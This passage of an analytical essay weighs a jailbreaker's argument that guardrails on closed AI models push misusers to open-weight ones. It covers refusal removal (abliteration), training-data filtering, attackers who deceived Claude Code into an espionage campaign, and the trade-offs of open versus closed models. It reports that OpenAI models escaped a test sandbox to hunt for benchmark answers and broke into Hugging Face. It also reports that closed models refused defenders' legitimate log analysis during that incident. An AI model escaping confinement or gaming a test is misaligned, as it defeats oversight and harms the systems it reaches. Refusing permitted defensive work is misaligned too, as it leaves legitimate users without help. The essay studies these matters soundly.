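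Removing the model's refusals greatly raised its score on one biology test, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered one beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance. Scores on the hacking tests didn't change, because the original had never refused them. Overall, the altered model did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. It was slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology, but the researchers hadn't given those models the same extra training, so the real difference may have been smaller. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below "High".

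This supports Pliny to some extent, since it means a fully uncensored gpt-oss would have added little to what was already available. It supports releases in 2026 much less. The hacking results in particular are out of date, because every model in the study failed to break into the simulated networks without hints, and a year later GLM-5.3 was writing working browser exploits. Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in marginal risk as a standard, since a series of releases, each only a little more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them appearing to add much.

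### Knowledge that was never in the model

Abliteration removes a model's refusals but adds no knowledge, so a developer might protect a model by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. The abliterated model would then lack the information needed to answer dangerous questions.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could protect open-weight models this way. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but no better than guessing on one form of the biology test.

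The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Newer versions of those safeguards haven't done much better. In *TamperBench* (2026), which covers nine kinds of tampering with 21 open-weight models, the defences built in during safety training largely failed.

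OpenAI saw less effect from a milder measure, roughly halving several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss. The model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such cut. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues were trying to remove nearly all the relevant documents, and a model may learn a fact perfectly well from half as many.

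Filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the passage. But no defence worked when the researchers combined the passage with further training. They note that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is true for an expert, but a beginner might need the model to explain it.

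Filtering also works poorly against malware, because writing malware takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, and a developer would struggle to remove the first ability without harming the second. Filtering is most useful against biological threats, where the physical controls Pliny relies on are incomplete and some of the necessary knowledge is specialised enough to leave out.

Pliny has not commented publicly on filtering training data, but would probably dislike it because it leaves outside researchers fewer "dark corners" to explore. Filtering might still hinder specialists less than a classifier does. The chemistry professor who was locked out of Claude could give a filtered open-weight model the papers missing from its training data and get help with them, but anyone else who had the papers could do the same.

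## Do guardrails on closed models push users to open ones?

Another of Pliny's arguments against guardrails is that, even if they work, people refused by a closed model can take the same request to an open one. In one version of this substitution argument, guardrails prevent little harm because the misusers they stop switch to open models. In the other, over-broad filters drive away people with legitimate work, such as the chemistry professor who could no longer use Claude.

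### The argument about misusers

Pliny gave the first version on TWiT in December 2025, when Jarvis asked whether guardrails were possible. Pliny expected the companies to keep adding classifiers and thought they might eventually get a system narrow enough to behave as they wanted. But by then, a malicious actor whose jailbreak had stopped working would "switch to the open source model" and fine-tune it for the task. On Latent Space, Pliny said that any "seasoned attacker" would do this very quickly, and that linking guardrails to safety was "a waste of time".

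The argument needs four premises:

- Guardrails stop some misusers of closed models.
- An open-weight model of nearly equal ability is available.
- Its own guardrails come off cheaply.
- Switching to it costs a misuser little.

If all of these premises are true, guardrails on closed models prevent little harm. The least controversial premise is that guardrails on open models are easy to remove, since fine-tuning and abliteration both do this. Pliny qualified the premise about ability, saying that it might be a different story if the labs were "so far ahead of open source" that they could keep things under control, but did not say how far ahead they would need to be.

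Pliny boasts of breaking every model on "day one". If everyone could do that, no misuser would need to switch to an open model. But Pliny can also believe, without contradiction, that guardrails stop some misusers, because the two claims apply to different people. The claims can be combined into an argument that guardrails either fail to stop a misuser or send that misuser to an open model.

Pliny's record only shows what one very practised person can do. Even Pliny told TWiT that some models had become harder to break in one attempt after their developers trained them on Pliny's prompts. A less skilled person may give up on breaking a closed model, and might also give up on setting up an open one, though Pliny makes both tasks easier by publishing prompts and altered models. The dilemma also leaves out people who get past the guardrails to misuse a model, but whom the company later catches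 because it can see what they are doing.

Guardrails on closed models can prevent much of the harm from misuse even if most of the misusers they stop switch to open models. As a hypothetical example, suppose these misusers would each have done the same amount of harm, 60% of them switch, and the open model gives them 80% of the harmful help they would have got from the closed one. Then 48% of the harm remains (0.6 × 0.8), so the guardrails have prevented slightly more than half of it. For 90% of the harm to remain, both figures would have to be much higher, such as 95% each.

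Jailbreaks reduce the benefit further. If guardrails initially stop only half of misusers, they prevent 26% of the total harm in this example instead of 52%.

Treating all misusers alike probably overstates how much guardrails help, since experienced attackers do more harm than most. If the 60% who switch would have caused 90% of the harm, 72% of it remains. The fraction *c* could even be above 1, because someone who has fine-tuned an open model for crime doesn't have to get around refusals or worry about losing an account.

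### How close open models are

Pliny made the argument when the gap between open and closed models was small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at four months for January to May 2026.

Some other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on April 2026 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

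These figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how much better closed models are now. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 on a general index to that of GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by June.

A lag in months also doesn't translate directly into *c*, which depends on what the misuser wants to do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how low it can be. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to develop attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

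The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which makes the comparison suitable because *c* concerns the help a misuser would have got without guardrails. In a second test, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards never blocked any of them.

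By August, Axios reports, GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%, but it trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai ran the exploit comparison itself. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of hacking ability.

Benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed with open models and think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

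For ordinary crime, the difference may hardly matter. A commentary in Lawfare describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, giving vague, unskilled prompts and letting Claude work out the technical details. According to the commentary, Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, would now do just as well. So *c* is probably close to 1 for routine break-ins and much lower for attacks that need the best available model.

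Pliny's condition therefore holds for some harms but not others, and only for a while. If open models catch up in about half a year, guardrails on the best closed models delay the worst misuse more than they prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the delay as a chance for defenders with the best closed models to prepare.

How much they can do in that time varies. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. For some attacks, the delay is already over. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

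### What attackers have chosen

In the best-known case, skilled attackers used a closed model even though its developer could watch them, which would be surprising if switching were as easy as Pliny suggests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work after the attackers deceived it about who they were and what the work was for.

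Open-weight alternatives were available when Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship at the time, scores 144.7, a difference within the margins of error. The attackers may have found Claude Code more convenient, or better at long tasks than the scores suggest, but the availability of an open model with similar scores did not make them switch.

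Pliny discussed the campaign on Latent Space soon after Anthropic disclosed it, and said the attackers had used a method Pliny had already come across while experimenting with Claude. John V said Pliny had publicly warned about it eleven months earlier. Neither explained why a state-sponsored group would choose a closed model.

The case supports Pliny's claim that skilled people get past guardrails, but it doesn't show whether they switch to open models when they can't. The group had no need to switch until Anthropic noticed its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Keeping the model closed still had some value after refusals failed, because Anthropic could have done none of this if the attackers had been running an open model on their own computers.

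People kept misusing Claude as open models improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, criminals and spyware vendors. One group, apparently Russian spies, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A group like that could surely have set up an open model instead.

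None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Some misusers who cannot get what they want from Fable may also switch to an older Claude model, which is still closed, instead of an open one.

The report also shows the limits of monitoring, since banning an account deters attackers less when it belongs to somebody else. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

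We can't work out *s* from reports like this, because a company sees only the misusers who stay. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open models to avoid this monitoring. There are some signs of that. Axios mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though agent software can often run on closed models too.

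According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, sellers advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. The sellers evidently thought that criminals wanted a model nobody could monitor.

Transmit Security cites a finding by CrowdStrike, also a security company, that criminal forums mention ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Mentions are a poor measure of use, since people also talk about what is famous. But CrowdStrike's report sensibly suggests that criminals prefer hosted products because they are easy to get and need no infrastructure.

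The infrastructure matters because the open models closest to the frontier are very large. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI within a year or less. A misuser with only a home computer may therefore be further behind than the usual figures for open models suggest. Renting a larger machine or using a hosting company solves this, but costs money and may bring back some of the oversight the misuser wanted to escape.

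### People with legitimate work

The second version of the argument needs no assumptions about criminals. But the chemistry professor whom Pliny described on TWiT is a weak example, because the professor didn't move to an open model. Pliny jailbroke Claude instead. Pliny complained about Claude Fable 5's restrictions on 10 June 2026, the day after the model launched, but the complaint isn't evidence that anyone left.

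A much better example came a month later, when an AI agent broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. The site's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to use closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

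In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the closed models whose guardrails hindered the defenders as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models, also closed, that had escaped from a restricted test environment while looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark.

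Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems, but said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

It is hard to tell how common such cases are because Anthropic's refusal figure is an average across all users. Even an unaltered open model might help some specialists. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with. That helps biologists with legitimate questions, but GLM-5.2 presumably also answers more questions from people who mean harm.

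People also choose open models for other reasons, such as price, and there seems to be no good usage data that separates refusals from these other reasons. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also costs much less than the closed models it competes with. A business that moves to K3 to save money adds to the popularity of open models for a reason unrelated to guardrails.

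AISI also lists privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and the assurance that a provider can't change or withdraw it. That assurance must have appealed to Fable users after the June suspension. Even Hugging Face had another reason to value GLM-5.2, because running it locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems.

Downloads of uncensored models are a better sign of dissatisfaction with refusals. An altered model costs as much to run as the original, so the main reason to prefer it is that it refuses less. Pliny's version of Gemma 4 had nearly 800,000 downloads, which suggests that many people want fewer refusals. But many of them may have been using open models already, in which case they did not leave a closed model over its guardrails.

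Pliny believes that most users would prefer a "much more liberated model" to the ones they get. On Latent Space, Pliny also said that guardrails make models less capable and creative, and that developers who care less about them seem to get better benchmark results for a model's size. If so, guardrails would give people a second reason to leave closed models and would help open ones catch up. Guardrails may well weaken closed models somewhat, but not enough to have erased their lead.

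The two versions of the substitution argument are in some tension. If an attacker can switch to an open model in an afternoon, a chemistry professor probably can too, and an unjustified refusal takes up little more of the professor's time than that afternoon. If switching is difficult, refusals do more damage to legitimate work, but they also hold back more attackers.

But the difficulty may not be the same for both. A professional criminal can set up an open model once and use it against many victims. A professor may need only a few answers, and Hugging Face had to find a replacement in the middle of a break-in. Guardrails do the most damage in cases like the last two. Developers could reduce this damage by vetting specialists in advance and giving them a less restricted version of the closed model, while keeping the filters for everyone else.
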